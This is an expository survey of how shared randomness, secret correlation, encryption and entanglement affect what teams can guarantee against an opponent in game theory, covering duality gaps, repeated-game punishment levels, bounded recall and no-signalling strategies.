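Schulman and Vazirani wanted to bound how much it matters which side commits first when *both* sides are teams. Their examples are firms, whose staff find it hard to coordinate, and species. In the weak-selection model of evolution, the genes of a species are teammates that share a payoff, each gene's variants are its actions, and the variants' frequencies are independent across genes.

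Let C be the payoff to Team B when both teams have shared randomness. If Team B commits first, using private coins, Team A can reply with its best combination of actions and needs no coins. Team B then gets C minus its own gain from shared randomness. If Team A commits first, using private coins, Team B gets C plus Team A's gain. The difference between the two outcomes, which Schulman and Vazirani call the *duality gap*, is therefore the sum of the two teams' gains.

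Suppose that payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and that both teams have k members with m actions each. A team's payoff, measured from the lowest possible value of −1, falls to no less than m^(1 − k) of what it was. Team B therefore loses at most (1 + C)(1 − m^(1 − k)), and Team A at most (1 − C)(1 − m^(1 − k)). When the two are added, C cancels:

duality gap ≤ 2(1 − m^(1 − k)).

With one player on each team, the gap is zero by the minimax theorem. When each player has two actions, Schulman and Vazirani prove that the maximum gap for teams of k players is exactly 2(1 − 2^(1 − k)). This is 1 for teams of two, 1.5 for teams of three, 1.75 for teams of four and 1.996 for teams of ten. The gap cannot exceed 2, the difference between the lowest and highest payoffs.

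The game that attains the maximum resembles the matching game. Every player on both teams says Heads or Tails. If both teams are unanimous, Team A wins when the two teams said the same word, and Team B wins when they said different words. If only one team is unanimous, that team wins. If neither is, the game is a tie.

With a shared coin on each side, both teams are always unanimous and each wins half the time, so C = 0. If Team A instead commits first with private coins, the chance that all its members say Heads and the chance that they all say Tails cannot both exceed 1/2ᵏ. Team B unanimously says whichever word Team A is less likely to agree on, and wins unless Team A unanimously says the same word, so Team A wins with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. For teams of two, the side that commits first wins a quarter of the time and loses three quarters, for an average payoff of −1/2. Team B's payoff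 is therefore −1/2 if it commits first and 1/2 if Team A does, a gap of 1.

With more than two words, the worst case is harder to construct, because a team that only has to be unanimous can agree more often by using only a few words. Schulman and Vazirani instead use a list of random plans, each of which assigns a word to every member. A team that plays a plan from the list beats one that does not.

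Members who randomise separately cannot play many of these plans with reasonable probability. In a team of 30 with three words, two random plans differ for about 20 of the members. If the team wants to play both equally often, each of those 20 must choose at random between two words. For each plan, the chance that all 20 follow it is then only about one in a million.

A table decides which of two plans on the list wins, and for any small set of plans, some other plan beats them all. The mathematician Paul Erdős proved in 1963 that such tables exist. The team that replies can therefore choose a plan that beats the few plans its rivals are likely to play. For any fixed number of words, the gap comes close to 2(1 − m^(−k)) as the teams grow, so the bound has nearly the right form, though the paper leaves open the exact maximum for three or more words. In these games the teams are evenly matched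 if both have shared randomness, but a large team that must commit first without it loses almost every time.

Schulman and Vazirani also let individual players commit in an arbitrary order. In the game of unanimous words, two early commitments can cause most of Team A's loss. If two members of Team A fix their probabilities before anyone on Team B does, then either the chance that both say Heads or the chance that both say Tails is at most 1/4. Team B can choose the corresponding word and get at least 1/2, however many members of Team A have yet to commit. Swapping two adjacent players in the order can change the value by 1/4 or more.

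In another of their games, no single commitment matters much. The payoff varies smoothly with the number of players on each team who choose action 1. If 100 members toss private coins, this number has a standard deviation of at most 5, so the other team can predict it well. With a shared coin they could all choose 1 or all choose 0, and the standard deviation would be 50. For teams of k players, swapping two neighbours in the order of commitment changes the value by less than 7/(9k), which is under 0.008 when k is 100. These small changes add up to a duality gap of at least 2/9 for teams of two or more.

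### Measuring the loss in random games

These are worst cases. Basilico and colleagues also measured the price of uncorrelation in games with random payoffs between 0 and 1, in which two, three or four teammates with identical payoffs faced one opponent. They generated 100 games for each size.

The coordinated value comes from a linear program, but the independent value is much harder to find, because the team's payoff is a product of the members' probabilities. Basilico and colleagues compared four methods:

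| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global optimisation | The solver BARON searches for the best strategy and also computes an upper limit on it | Best strategies overall, but it ran out of memory on the largest games |
| Conversion | Finds the best joint strategy, then lets one member keep their own probabilities and the others choose uniformly | Solved every game. At least 80 percent of BARON's result for two teammates, and 60 percent for more |
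| Enumeration | Tries every strategy in which each member picks from a short list | Feasible only for small games |
| One member at a time | Improves one member's strategy by linear programming while the others stay fixed, and repeats | Solved every game. Close to BARON's result for two teammates |

The solver BARON usually found the exact optimum for two teammates with up to 15 actions each. With up to 130 actions, it found strategies provably worth over 70 percent of the optimum.

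Enumeration uses the sampling idea behind Lipton and Young's short lists. A team with shared randomness needs only one list, but when members randomise separately, the algorithm has to search for a good list for each member, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. For two teammates with 5 actions each and a permitted error of 0.1, it would have to try more than 2⁴¹ combinations.

The result of improving one member at a time depends on the starting point. If Ada and Bertrand both start the matching game by always saying Tails, neither can improve the guarantee alone, so the algorithm stops at 0. Basilico and colleagues therefore restarted it from many random strategies.

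The price of uncorrelation was small in the games Basilico and colleagues tested. For two teammates, the ratio settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew, although the worst case is m, or 100 when each player has 100 actions. It was also close to 1 for larger teams, though it rose with the number of teammates. The true ratios could be lower but not higher, because Basilico and colleagues divided the exact coordinated value by the value of the best product strategy BARON found, which may not be optimal.

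But random games are a mild test of how much a team can lose by randomising separately. Suppose the payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two teammates each choose uniformly among 100 actions. Their expected payoff is an average over 10,000 payoffs, which is close to 1/2 whatever the opponent does. Since the coordinated value is at most 1, it could hardly be more than twice the value without coordination. In the matching game with 100 words, only one combination in 10,000 wins against any given word, so teammates who choose uniformly and separately almost never win.

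They repeated the experiment on several families of games with two teammates, and in most of them the ratio behaved as it did in the random games. The exception was a family based on Bertrand oligopoly, a model in which firms compete by setting prices. In those games, shared randomness seemed to become more valuable as the number of possible prices increased.

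## 1986 to 2026: Repeated games, and how teammates create a shared secret during play

A team that plays the same game repeatedly can use its own past as a source of randomness. Once Bertrand has heard Ada say a word that she chose with a private coin, both of them know how the coin landed. If the opponent did not hear her, they can use the result as a shared secret in the next round. Such secrets also matter outside team games, because they affect how severely a group can punish one of its members.

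### What a threat is worth

In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round and can base their actions on what happened before. *Folk theorems* describe which average payoffs they can sustain. Players keep to an arrangement because the others will punish anyone who departs from it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a standard version for players who see each other's actions and value future payoffs somewhat less than present ones. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than their *punishment level*, the lowest average payoff to which the others can hold them. This is true of every two-player game, but for three or more players Fudenberg and Maskin also assumed that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players.

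Ada, Bertrand and the opponent do not meet this condition on their own, because their payoffs all lie on one line. Suppose instead that the three have other dealings with one another, and that Ada and Bertrand make the opponent play the matching game only if he breaks an agreement. They can then hold him to −1/4 a round with private coins or to −1/2 with a hidden shared coin. If they have the shared coin, he will therefore keep an agreement that gives him −0.3 a round, but if they have only private coins, he will not.

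The number that applies depends on what he sees. If he sees both words after every round and remembers them, he knows everything Ada and Bertrand have learned about each other from past play. Given that common record, their next tosses are independent, so he can treat every round as a fresh game against two private coins and keep his average loss to at most 1/4.

Punishing with private coins is also hard to enforce, because a punisher who picked the word she preferred looks just like one who tossed a coin as she should have. Fudenberg and Maskin explain in a later paper that this is not a problem if players care only about their long-run average payoff, since a gain in finitely many rounds doesn't change that average. If players discount the future, later play must make up for any difference in the punisher's payoff between words. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) considers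 strategies that remain in equilibrium at every sufficiently high degree of patience. Compensation that suits one degree of patience is usually wrong for another, so the folk theorem in that paper needs a different notion of the punishment level.

### What the opponent must not see

Gossner and Hörner (2006), in *When is the individually rational payoff in a repeated game equal to…*, worked out which kinds of observation let punishers do better than they could with private coins alone. Their example is a version of the matching game in which two lovers each go to a bridge or a cottage, and they succeed if they choose the same place and their chaperone chooses the other. The independent and coordinated values are again 1/4 and 1/2.

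A little private information is enough to raise the lovers' chance of success above 1/4. Suppose that after each round all three players learn what everyone did, but with probability 1 − ε both lovers also receive the same mark, one of two equally likely ones, which the duenna does not see. They can use it as the coin for the next round and succeed with probability at least (1 − ε)/2. Even if the duenna sees the lovers' choices perfectly, they can also get a shared coin from false reports of her choices, provided the reports are random and both lovers receive the same one.

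Even a signal that everyone sees can create a secret. Suppose all three learn only whether the lovers chose the same place. Each lover also knows their own choice, so after a match both know where they were, and the duenna does not. In Gossner and Hörner's strategy, the lovers choose places by tossing private coins in odd rounds, and if they match, they return to the same place in the next round. They succeed with probability 1/4 in odd rounds and 3/8 in even ones. They can do better by returning to the place of their first match in every later round. The duenna learns that they keep matching but not where, so from then on they succeed half the time. This works only if she can't find out whether she foiled them, because that would tell her where they had been.

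Sometimes teammates' signals depend on each other and still do not help. In another of Gossner and Hörner's examples, each player receives one of two signals before choosing. The duenna's two signals are equally likely, and they lead her to these probabilities for the four combinations of the lovers' signals:

| The duenna's information | First, first | First, second | Second, first | Second, second |
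|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her first signal | 2/9 | 0 | 5/9 | 2/9 |
| Her second signal | 2/9 | 5/9 | 0 | 2/9 |
| A blur: 1/5 first, 4/5 second | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 |

Neither of the first two rows is a product strategy, but the duenna can blur her signal by switching it to the other one with probability 4/5 and acting only on the result. The last row gives her beliefs after one of the two blurred signals. The lovers' signals are independent in that row, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 for one lover and 1/3 and 2/3 for the other. The other blurred signal leads to a similar row. She can therefore keep the lovers from getting more than private coins would give them, in this or any other game.

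Gossner and Hörner prove that in a single round with signals beforehand, the punishment level equals the one for private coins in *every* payoff table if and only if the punished player can blur their own information until the others' signals look independent. In a repeated game, the corresponding condition is sufficient for the two levels to be equal, and they are nearly equal if the players' observations nearly satisfy it.

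### Spending and saving a secret

When teammates toss private coins in a round, they gain a new shared secret but seldom win. Using the secret lets them win more often but may reveal it to the opponent. *Secret Correlation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Gossner and Tomala, 2007) finds the best long-run compromise for a class of games. In these games, teammates see each other's actions. The opponent sees only a signal, whose probabilities depend on the team's actions and not on his own, and he does not learn the score. The team wants the highest long-run average payoff it can guarantee.

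Their theorem measures secrets by *entropy*, the number of bits of uncertainty in a random outcome. A coin that shows Heads with probability p has entropy

h(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. In a given round, let k be the part of the shared secret that the team uses, a the members' actions and s the opponent's signal. Each member randomises privately, with probabilities that may depend on k. If the team's actions determine the signal, the team's stock of secret randomness changes by

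H(a | k) − H(s).

The first term is the fresh randomness in the team's actions, as measured by someone who already knows k, and the second is the information in the opponent's signal. Gossner and Tomala prove that the most the team can guarantee is the highest average payoff of any plan, or alternation between plans, for which the average change is not negative.

A team cannot exceed this limit, because it cannot use more shared secret randomness than it has accumulated. To reach the limit, the members play a long block of rounds, then convert whatever the opponent has not learned from it into nearly perfect shared coin flips for the next block.

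Suppose the opponent in the matching game hears Bertrand's word after each round but not Ada's. The simplest plan is to alternate. In odd rounds, Ada and Bertrand toss private coins and win a quarter of the time. In even rounds, both say Ada's word from the previous round and win half the time. On average, they win 3/8 of the time.

They can do better by mixing the two kinds of round. In every round they use one secret fair bit, which picks a word. Each of them says that word with probability 1 − p and the other word with probability p, tossing privately. Whatever the opponent says, the team wins with probability

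((1 − p)² + p²)/2.

The two private tosses together have entropy 2h(p). Bertrand's word looks like a fair coin toss to the opponent, so H(s) = 1 and the stock changes by 2h(p) − 1 each round.

| Chance p of departing from the secret word | Payoff | Change in the secret, bits per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | +1 |
| 0.25 | 0.313 | +0.62 |
| 0.11 | 0.402 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.453 | −0.43 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

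The balance is zero when h(p) = 1/2, at p ≈ 0.11, and the team then wins 40.2 percent of the time. Bertrand's word reveals half a bit about the secret word and leaves the other half bit hidden. Ada's departures, which the opponent does not hear, add another half bit, which gives the team the one bit it needs for the next round.

Gossner, Laraki and Tomala (2009), in *Informationally optimal correlation*, studied how a team should use its secret to produce given frequencies of joint actions, and solved the problem completely for two members with two actions each. Ada and Bertrand could say each matching pair with probability 0.402 by using the secret to pick one word for both of them in 61 percent of rounds and tossing private fair coins in the rest. The opponent would see the same frequencies as with the slightly unreliable coins, but the team would create only 0.78 bits of fresh randomness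 a round against the 1 bit that he hears, so it would run out of secrets. With the slightly unreliable coins, the team gets the same payoff and never runs out.

In this game, the same plan is best in every round. In some other games, a team does best only if it alternates between building up its secret and using it, which is why Goldberg's companion article to Gossner and Tomala's is subtitled *The Need for Nonstationary Strategies*.

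### Opponents who forget

Even when everyone hears every word, teammates can share a secret if they remember more than their opponent. A player has *recall m* if he can base his next action only on the last m rounds. Suppose the opponent has recall m and the teammates remember one round more. For m + 1 rounds, Ada and Bertrand choose their words by tossing private coins. From then on, both say whatever Ada said m + 1 rounds earlier. The opponent heard that word, but it is now one round too old for him to remember. Mailath and Olszewski, in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall*, credit this kind of concealed correlation to 1994 work by Lehrer and by Gilboa and Schmeidler.

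The opponent can counter by using his own words as notes. He remembers what he says, so if he repeats Ada's word one round after her, his copy stays in his memory one round longer than the original. But when he uses a word as a note, he can't also choose it to avoid the word Ada and Bertrand are about to say. Bavly and Peretz point out that the teammates hear his notes too, and can use them to correlate their actions better.

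The teammates themselves need not have better memory than their opponent. In *Online Concealed Correlation and Bounded Rationality*, Neyman and Bavly (2014) showed that strong players can coordinate the actions of weak ones and conceal the coordination from an opponent of intermediate strength. This holds both for players with bounded recall and for finite automata, which have a limited number of internal states. They also derived a folk theorem for a class of games in which a designer sends public signals.

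Peretz (2013), in *Correlation through bounded recall strategies*, found that a group can do this even if all players have equal recall. Each teammate privately and independently draws a complete rule for responding to the last k rounds. Because the teammates apply their rules to the same recent history, their actions become related as play goes on. In the matching game, as Bavly and Peretz explain, two such teammates can produce a sequence of matching words that repeats only after about 2k rounds. To an observer who sees fewer rounds than that and takes no notes, each round looks like a new shared coin flip.

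Bavly and Peretz then asked how much more memory the opponent needs to be safe. They assume that everyone sees all actions, that nobody has another channel of communication, and that each player draws a rule with bounded recall at the start and tosses no coins afterwards. Together with earlier results, their theorem gives three cases for the matching game:

| The opponent's recall m, compared with his punishers' recall k | His punishment level |
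|---|---|
| At most a fixed multiple of k | Close to −1/2, if Ada has enough interchangeable ways of saying one of her words |
| Growing faster than any multiple of k, but more slowly than exponentially | −1/4 |
| Growing exponentially, at a high enough rate | 0 |

The condition in the first row comes from Peretz's proof. Extra ways of saying a word do not affect who wins, but they let each round carry more information that the teammates can use to correlate their choices. In the last row, the opponent can see so far back that he can predict even a teammate's private choices, so the punishers gain nothing by keeping their words secret.

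The theorem also limits the damage for given memories. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the punishers can push the opponent below his level for private coins by at most

2 × √(ln(N) × k/m),

plus an error that vanishes as memories grow, where N is the number of combinations of everyone's actions. In the matching game N is 8. An opponent who remembers 10,000 times as much as his punishers can therefore lose only about 0.03 more than he would to private coins. The formula is weak for smaller ratios, though. It improves on the obvious limit of 1/4 only when his recall is more than about 133 times theirs. For automata, the same result holds with the logarithm of the number of states in place of recall.

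### Opponents who cannot decode

Teammates can also share a secret through public messages if their opponent lacks the computing power to decode them. In *Repeated games played by cryptographically sophisticated players* (Gossner, 1998), the players are computers that must choose their actions in polynomial time, which means their computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They can communicate, but every player hears every message. Gossner also assumes that a *trapdoor function* exists, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a key.

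In the simplest scheme, Bertrand announces a scrambling function that is hard to reverse without a key, and keeps the key secret. Ada tosses a coin, scrambles the result together with some random padding, and announces the scrambled message. Bertrand can unscramble it, but the opponent, who hears the same message, can do little better than guess the result. Gossner proved a folk theorem for players with limited computing power, in which the punishment level is the one for joint strategies. That level is −1/2 in the matching game. An opponent with unlimited computing power could also unscramble the message, and the level would then be −1/4.

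*The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) used encryption to make equilibria easier to find. Borgs and colleagues had earlier suggested that no efficient method could find even an approximate Nash equilibrium of a repeated game. With three or more players, the punishment level for private coins is as hard to compute as a team's best private strategy, whereas a linear program gives the level for joint strategies. Halpern and colleagues assumed that public-key encryption exists and that players are polynomial-time machines that keep track of their state between rounds. The punishers can then share secrets, and an efficient algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium.

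### Two robots and a door

In all these games, a team that fails a round loses only that round. A team can lose much more when a single failure ends the game. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots that must push an object through a sliding door. The paper is a companion to *Dicey Games* from largely the same group. At every step, each robot pushes left or right, and the opponent opens the door on one of the two sides. If both robots push towards the open side, the object goes through and they win. If both push towards the closed side, nothing happens and they try again. If they push in different directions, the object breaks and they lose for good.

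With a hidden shared coin, the robots always push the same way. They get through with probability 1/2 at each step and never break anything, so they win with probability 1.

With private fair coins, both push towards the open side with probability 1/4 and towards the closed side with probability 1/4, and they break the object with probability 1/2. If v is their probability of eventually winning, then

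v = 1/4 + v/4,

so v = 1/3. Other coins do worse. Suppose each robot pushes left with probability r, where r is at least 1/2. The opponent always opens the right side, so the robots win at once with probability (1 − r)² and try again with probability r². This gives v = (1 − r)²/(1 − r²) = (1 − r)/(1 + r), which is largest at r = 1/2. Using different coins for the two robots does not help either.

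If the opponent must commit first, the robots win with probability 1 without any coins, by both pushing at each step towards the side that is more likely to be open. The gain from shared randomness is thus 2/3, compared with 1/4 in the matching game, because robots with private coins risk breaking the object every time they try again. With three robots that must all agree, the same calculation gives a win probability of 1/7 with private coins.

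The robots cannot build up a secret while they wait. If nothing happened at the last step, each robot knows that the other pushed the same way as itself. But the opponent knows which side was closed, so it also knows which way they pushed. In other games, players might find a secret this way, as the lovers did after their first match. Brice and colleagues exclude this by definition, because strategies in their model depend on the sequence of states the game has passed through, which the opponent also sees, and not on past actions.

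Under this assumption they prove that the team does not need memory. If some strategy with private coins reaches the target with probability strictly greater than t, however the opponent replies, then so does a *memoryless* strategy, in which each member's probabilities depend only on the current state. To prove this, they calculate the probability of success the team can guarantee within one step, two steps and so on. For the robots these probabilities are 1/4, 5/16, 21/64, ..., approaching 1/3. Once one exceeds t, they construct a memoryless strategy that always has a chance of progress towards the target. A similar but separate argument covers winning with probability exactly 1.

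The result depends on the opponent being able to remember. If only the opponent must be memoryless, the team can sometimes do better by using memory. It can wait in a safe state, observe how often the opponent chooses each action, and then exploit what it has learned.

### How hard the robots' problem is

To decide whether a team can beat a threshold t, one can now look for a suitable memoryless strategy, which is a finite list of probabilities. Brice and colleagues reduce this to whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Such problems form the class ∃R, and a computer can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory.

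The obvious equations do not work because they can have false solutions, as the door game shows. Besides tossing fair coins, the robots can both push left for ever, and if the opponent keeps the left side closed, they will stay where they are. If we assume that their position is worth v, this plan also gives v. Every number from 1/3 to 1 therefore satisfies the equation for the best strategy, although only 1/3 is correct. Brice and colleagues avoid the false solutions by paying the team λⁿ for reaching the target after n steps, with λ slightly below 1, so that reaching it later earns less. In the door game this gives λ/(4 − λ), which approaches 1/3 as λ approaches 1.

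They also prove that the threshold problem is NP-hard, even with three states, two teammates and one opponent. The proof starts from a known hard problem, deciding whether a network contains k points that are all linked to each other. In the corresponding game, each teammate names a position from 1 to k and a point in the network that they claim fills it, while the opponent names two positions. If the teammates' positions do not match the opponent's, all three choose again. If they do match, the game ends, and the team wins if the two points are linked, or identical when the two positions are the same. Otherwise it loses. If the network has k such points, the teammates agree on them beforehand, name positions at random and eventually win with probability 1. If it does not, they win with probability at most 3/4.

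All the difficulty comes from the private coins. With shared randomness, teammates could choose the two positions and any two linked points together each time, and win with probability 1 in any network with at least one link. Deciding whether a team can win with probability 1 takes polynomial time if the team has shared randomness, but is NP-complete if its coins are private. Nobody has proved the threshold problem NP-hard for teams with shared randomness.

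Brice and colleagues tested their algorithms on robots moving through wind, sensors whose radio channels an opponent jams, and agents who must meet while avoiding a pursuer. A solver that worked on all the equations at once could not solve even small games within ten minutes. Another improved the estimates one state at a time, using a fast but inexact optimiser. It handled the largest games and came close to the exact values where these were available. For the question of winning with probability 1, the algorithms solved games with more than 97,000 transitions between states.

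The distinction also matters for software that checks whether a group of machines can carry out a task. The tool PRISM-games treats a team as one player, so it would certify that the robots always get through the door, although robots with private coins fail two times in three against a hostile environment. Brice and colleagues found the same assumption in logics for reasoning about groups of players. In two of these, PATL and PAMC, the definitions do not include a shared source of randomness for the group, but the proofs implicitly assume one. Their own logic has separate symbols for teams with and without shared randomness. They leave open whether a computer can always decide if a team with private coins can get arbitrarily close to certain success, or if it can keep a system out of a bad state forever. For the second problem, memoryless strategies are no longer enough.

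## 2007 to 2026: Coins shared by some members, and resources stronger than a coin

A team can play any joint strategy if all its members see one hidden coin, but only product strategies if they toss separately. Some teams have stronger resources than a shared coin, such as a pair of entangled particles or an adviser who knows what each member has seen. Others have weaker ones, because only some members see any given coin. A small question-and-answer game ranks most of these resources.

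### Two questions, two answers

The opponent asks Ada and Bertrand one question each. Each question is a bit, 0 or 1, and each teammate answers with a bit without hearing the other's question or answer. They win if their answers match, unless both questions are 1, in which case their answers must differ. As before, the opponent knows their strategy but not how any coin will fall.

Fixed answers guarantee nothing, because every fixed plan loses on at least one of the four pairs of questions, and the opponent asks that pair. To win on all four, Ada's answer to 0 would have to equal Bertrand's answer to 0, which would have to equal Ada's answer to 1. Ada's answer to 1 would have to differ from Bertrand's answer to 1, which would have to equal Ada's answer to 0. Ada's answer to 0 would then have to differ from itself, which is impossible.

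With private coins the team can guarantee 1/2. Ada tosses a fair coin and says what it shows, so her answer matches Bertrand's half the time and differs half the time. To see that they cannot do better, let s₀ and s₁ be the probability that Ada answers 0 minus the probability that she answers 1, for each of her questions, and let t₀ and t₁ be the same for Bertrand. Their answers to questions a and b match with probability

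(1 + sₐtᵦ)/2.

To win more than half the time on every pair, they need s₀t₀, s₀t₁ and s₁t₀ to be positive and s₁t₁ to be negative. The product of these four numbers would then be negative, but it equals (s₀s₁t₀t₁)², which cannot be negative.

A single shared fair coin raises the guarantee to 3/4, if Bertrand also has a private coin:

| Shared coin | Ada answers | Bertrand, if asked 0 | Bertrand, if asked 1 |
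|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Always 0 | Answers 0 | Tosses his private coin |
| Tails | Whatever her question was | Tosses his private coin | Answers 0 |

On heads they always win if Bertrand's question is 0 and win half the time if it is 1. On tails the reverse is true. Whatever the opponent asks, they win with probability 3/4. No amount of shared randomness improves on this, because the opponent can pick the questions by tossing two fair coins. Any fixed plan then wins with probability at most 3/4, and a random choice among fixed plans does no better than the best of them.

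Teammates can do better with entangled particles than with any coin. Physicists can prepare two particles, one for each teammate, that each give a random result when measured. The results match with probability cos²(θ) when the measuring devices' angles differ by θ. Ada sets her device at 0° if her question is 0 and at 45° if it is 1. Bertrand sets his at 22.5° if his question is 0 and at −22.5° if it is 1. Their angles differ by 22.5° for three of the four pairs of questions, and by 67.5° when both questions are 1. They therefore win with probability cos²(22.5°), about 0.854, on every pair. Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that entangled particles cannot do better in this game.

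| What Ada and Bertrand have | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Fixed answers | 0 |
| Private coins | 1/2 |
| A shared coin | 3/4 |
| Entangled particles | About 0.854 |
| Any rule that forbids signalling | 1 |

If the opponent picks the questions with two fair coins, Ada and Bertrand can win 3/4 of the time with fixed answers, for example by both always answering 0. Shared coins help them only by hiding which plan they are following. Entangled particles help even when the team doesn't need to hide its plan, because they let the answers depend on the questions in ways that no random choice among fixed plans can reproduce.

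### Rules that forbid signalling

The last row of the table needs a definition. A strategy in this game gives the probability of answers x and y for each pair of questions a and b. It forbids signalling if neither teammate's answer depends on the other's question:

P(x | a, b) = P(x | a) and P(y | a, b) = P(y | b).

Suppose a device gives Ada the result of a fair coin toss and gives Bertrand the same result, or the opposite one if both questions are 1. They then always win. Each answer on its own is a fair coin toss whatever the questions were, so neither teammate learns anything about the other's question. Nobody knows how to build such a device without sending a message between them.

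Venkat Anantharam and Vivek Borkar came to this subject from the theory of decentralized control, in which several controllers with different information pursue one goal. In 2007 they asked whether shared randomness can produce every strategy that forbids signalling. The conjecture that it can seems natural, since Ada makes her choice without reference to Bertrand's observation and he makes his without reference to hers. They refuted it with a strategy that Dhingra and Kulkarni (2024), in *Revisiting Common Randomness, No-signaling and Information Structure in Decentralized Control*, set out in full. The questions are bits and the answers are 0, 1 or 2. Ada's answer is always equally likely to be any of the three, and Bertrand's follows from hers by a rule that depends on both questions:

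| Ada's question | Bertrand's question | His answer if hers is 0 | If hers is 1 | If hers is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Bertrand's answer is also equally likely to be any of the three in every row, so the teammates cannot use the strategy to signal. Suppose shared randomness could produce it. Once all the coins have landed, private ones included, each teammate has a fixed answer to each question, and these answers must obey every row. If Ada answers 0 to question 0, then by the last two rows Bertrand must answer 2 to question 0 and 1 to question 1. By the first row, Ada must then answer 1 to question 1, so by the second row Bertrand must answer 0 to question 0, which contradicts his answer of 2. The same contradiction arises if Ada answers 1 or 2 to question 0.

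The table becomes a game if the team wins when it satisfies the row for its questions, and this game has the same values as the game with bits. The team can satisfy any three of the rows, so it guarantees 3/4 by picking at random which row to violate, and it cannot do better with coins alone.

When questions and answers are all bits, the strategies that forbid signalling form a solid with 24 corners. Sixteen corners are fixed plans, and the mixtures of these plans form a smaller solid containing exactly the strategies that shared randomness can produce. The other eight corners are the perfect device and its variants, with questions or answers relabelled. To test whether a strategy lies outside the smaller solid, physicists use an inequality that Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt published in 1969. It limits a sum with one term for each pair of questions. Each term is the probability that the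 answers match minus the probability that they differ, with the sign reversed when both questions are 1. Shared randomness can bring the sum to at most 2, which corresponds to the limit of 3/4 because a team's average chance of winning is 1/2 plus an eighth of the sum. Entangled particles reach about 2.83 and the perfect device reaches 4.

### Does forbidding signalling mean not communicating?

Anantharam and Borkar treated every strategy that forbids signalling as one that separated controllers might legitimately use, and took their result to show a limitation of shared randomness. Dhingra and Kulkarni doubt that every such strategy is legitimate. In their example, Ada and Bertrand always win the question game if Bertrand's question is 1, and win two times in three if it is 0. The strategy forbids signalling, but coins cannot produce it. With coins, Bertrand's answer to 1 would always have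 to match Ada's answer to 0 and differ from her answer to 1, so her two answers would be opposites. His answer to 0 would then match exactly one of them, so the two chances of a match would add up to 1, but in this strategy they add up to 4/3.

Dhingra and Kulkarni give two ways to produce the strategy. An adviser can look at both questions and send the teammates a common signal that depends on them. Or the teammates can share a random number from 1 to 3 and sometimes talk:

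- If the number is 1, Ada answers the opposite of her question and Bertrand repeats his.
- If it is 2, Ada repeats her question and Bertrand answers 0.
- If it is 3, Ada tosses a private coin for her answer and tells Bertrand both her question and her answer. He then gives the answer that wins.

In one round out of three, Bertrand knows Ada's question and uses it, but this can't be detected from the frequencies of his answers. The no-signalling condition restricts probabilities, so a strategy can satisfy it even if information passes between teammates in individual rounds. Dhingra and Kulkarni conclude that the condition is too weak to define a team that does not communicate, and that nobody can tell from a strategy alone whether the teammates communicated.

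The conclusion is right about their example, which even entangled particles cannot produce, by the same argument about opposites. But some strategies that coins cannot produce need no message, since a team with entangled particles can win the question game 85 percent of the time without sending one. A team's guarantee against an opponent therefore depends on whether it has coins, particles or a channel, and the set of strategies that forbid signalling gives only an upper limit on what coins or particles can achieve. The example also shows that a strategy coins cannot produce can still be no use against an opponent. Its worst case is 2/3, below the 3/4 that a shared coin guarantees, although its average over the four pairs of questions is 5/6.

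### When entanglement helps for good

*Quantum advantage in decentralized control of POMDPs* (Anantharam, 2024) returns to the subject with a problem that lasts many rounds and uses a puzzle called the Mermin–Peres square. A POMDP is a decision problem that unfolds over time and in which nobody sees the whole state of the world. In each round, Ada is told a row of a three-by-three grid and Bertrand is told a column. She fills her row with 1s and −1s whose product is 1, and he fills his column with 1s and −1s whose product is −1. They earn 1 if they wrote the same number in the cell where the row and column cross, and lose 1 otherwise.

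Every fixed plan fails in at least one of the nine cells. If Ada's and Bertrand's numbers agreed everywhere, they would form a single grid, and the product of all nine numbers would be 1 when multiplied by rows and −1 when multiplied by columns, which is impossible. So if the cells are equally likely, the average reward from a fixed plan is at most 8/9 − 1/9 = 7/9. With two pairs of entangled particles, Ada and Bertrand can measure a quantity for each cell of their row or column and write down the results. The products are then always correct and the numbers in the common cell always agree, so the reward is always 1.

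Anantharam assumes that, whatever has happened so far, each cell comes up next with probability greater than some positive number δ, so a team without entangled particles can't make up for them by learning to predict the next cell. Even if the teammates could see each other's past rows and columns and had unlimited shared randomness, any plan they used to fill in the grid would fail in at least one cell. They would therefore lose with probability at least δ in every round, and their long-run average payoff would be at most 1 − 2δ. With fresh entangled particles in every round, their average payoff is 1.

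The assumption is essential. In another of Anantharam's examples, the cells follow a fixed tour that visits each of the nine once and then repeats. On this tour, Ada sees rows 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 1, 2, 3, and Bertrand sees columns 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 1, 3, 1, 2. Within two steps each can work out where they are on the tour, and so what the other sees. From then on they agree on the common cell without entangled particles. In a single round with a random starting cell, entanglement would still raise their expected reward from 7/9 to 1, but it gives no long-run advantage.

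### Signals about the state of the world

Ada's row and Bertrand's column are private observations of a random state. An outsider could give the team a signal that is independent of this state, like a coin flip, or one that carries information about it. Meshram (2021), in *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games*, compares these kinds of signal for teams trying to minimize an expected cost. A *coordinator* only mixes the members' actions at random. A *consultant* knows what the members have observed and tells them something about it. A *mole* reports what the opposing team has observed.

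A coordinator doesn't help a team that faces only chance, by the same averaging argument that shows coins don't help against a fixed opponent. Meshram extends this to two opposed teams, provided the game has a saddle point in fixed rules, which turn each member's observation into one definite action. The argument that a saddle point in product strategies makes a shared coin useless also shows that a saddle point in fixed rules makes every coin useless, whether teammates toss separately or together.

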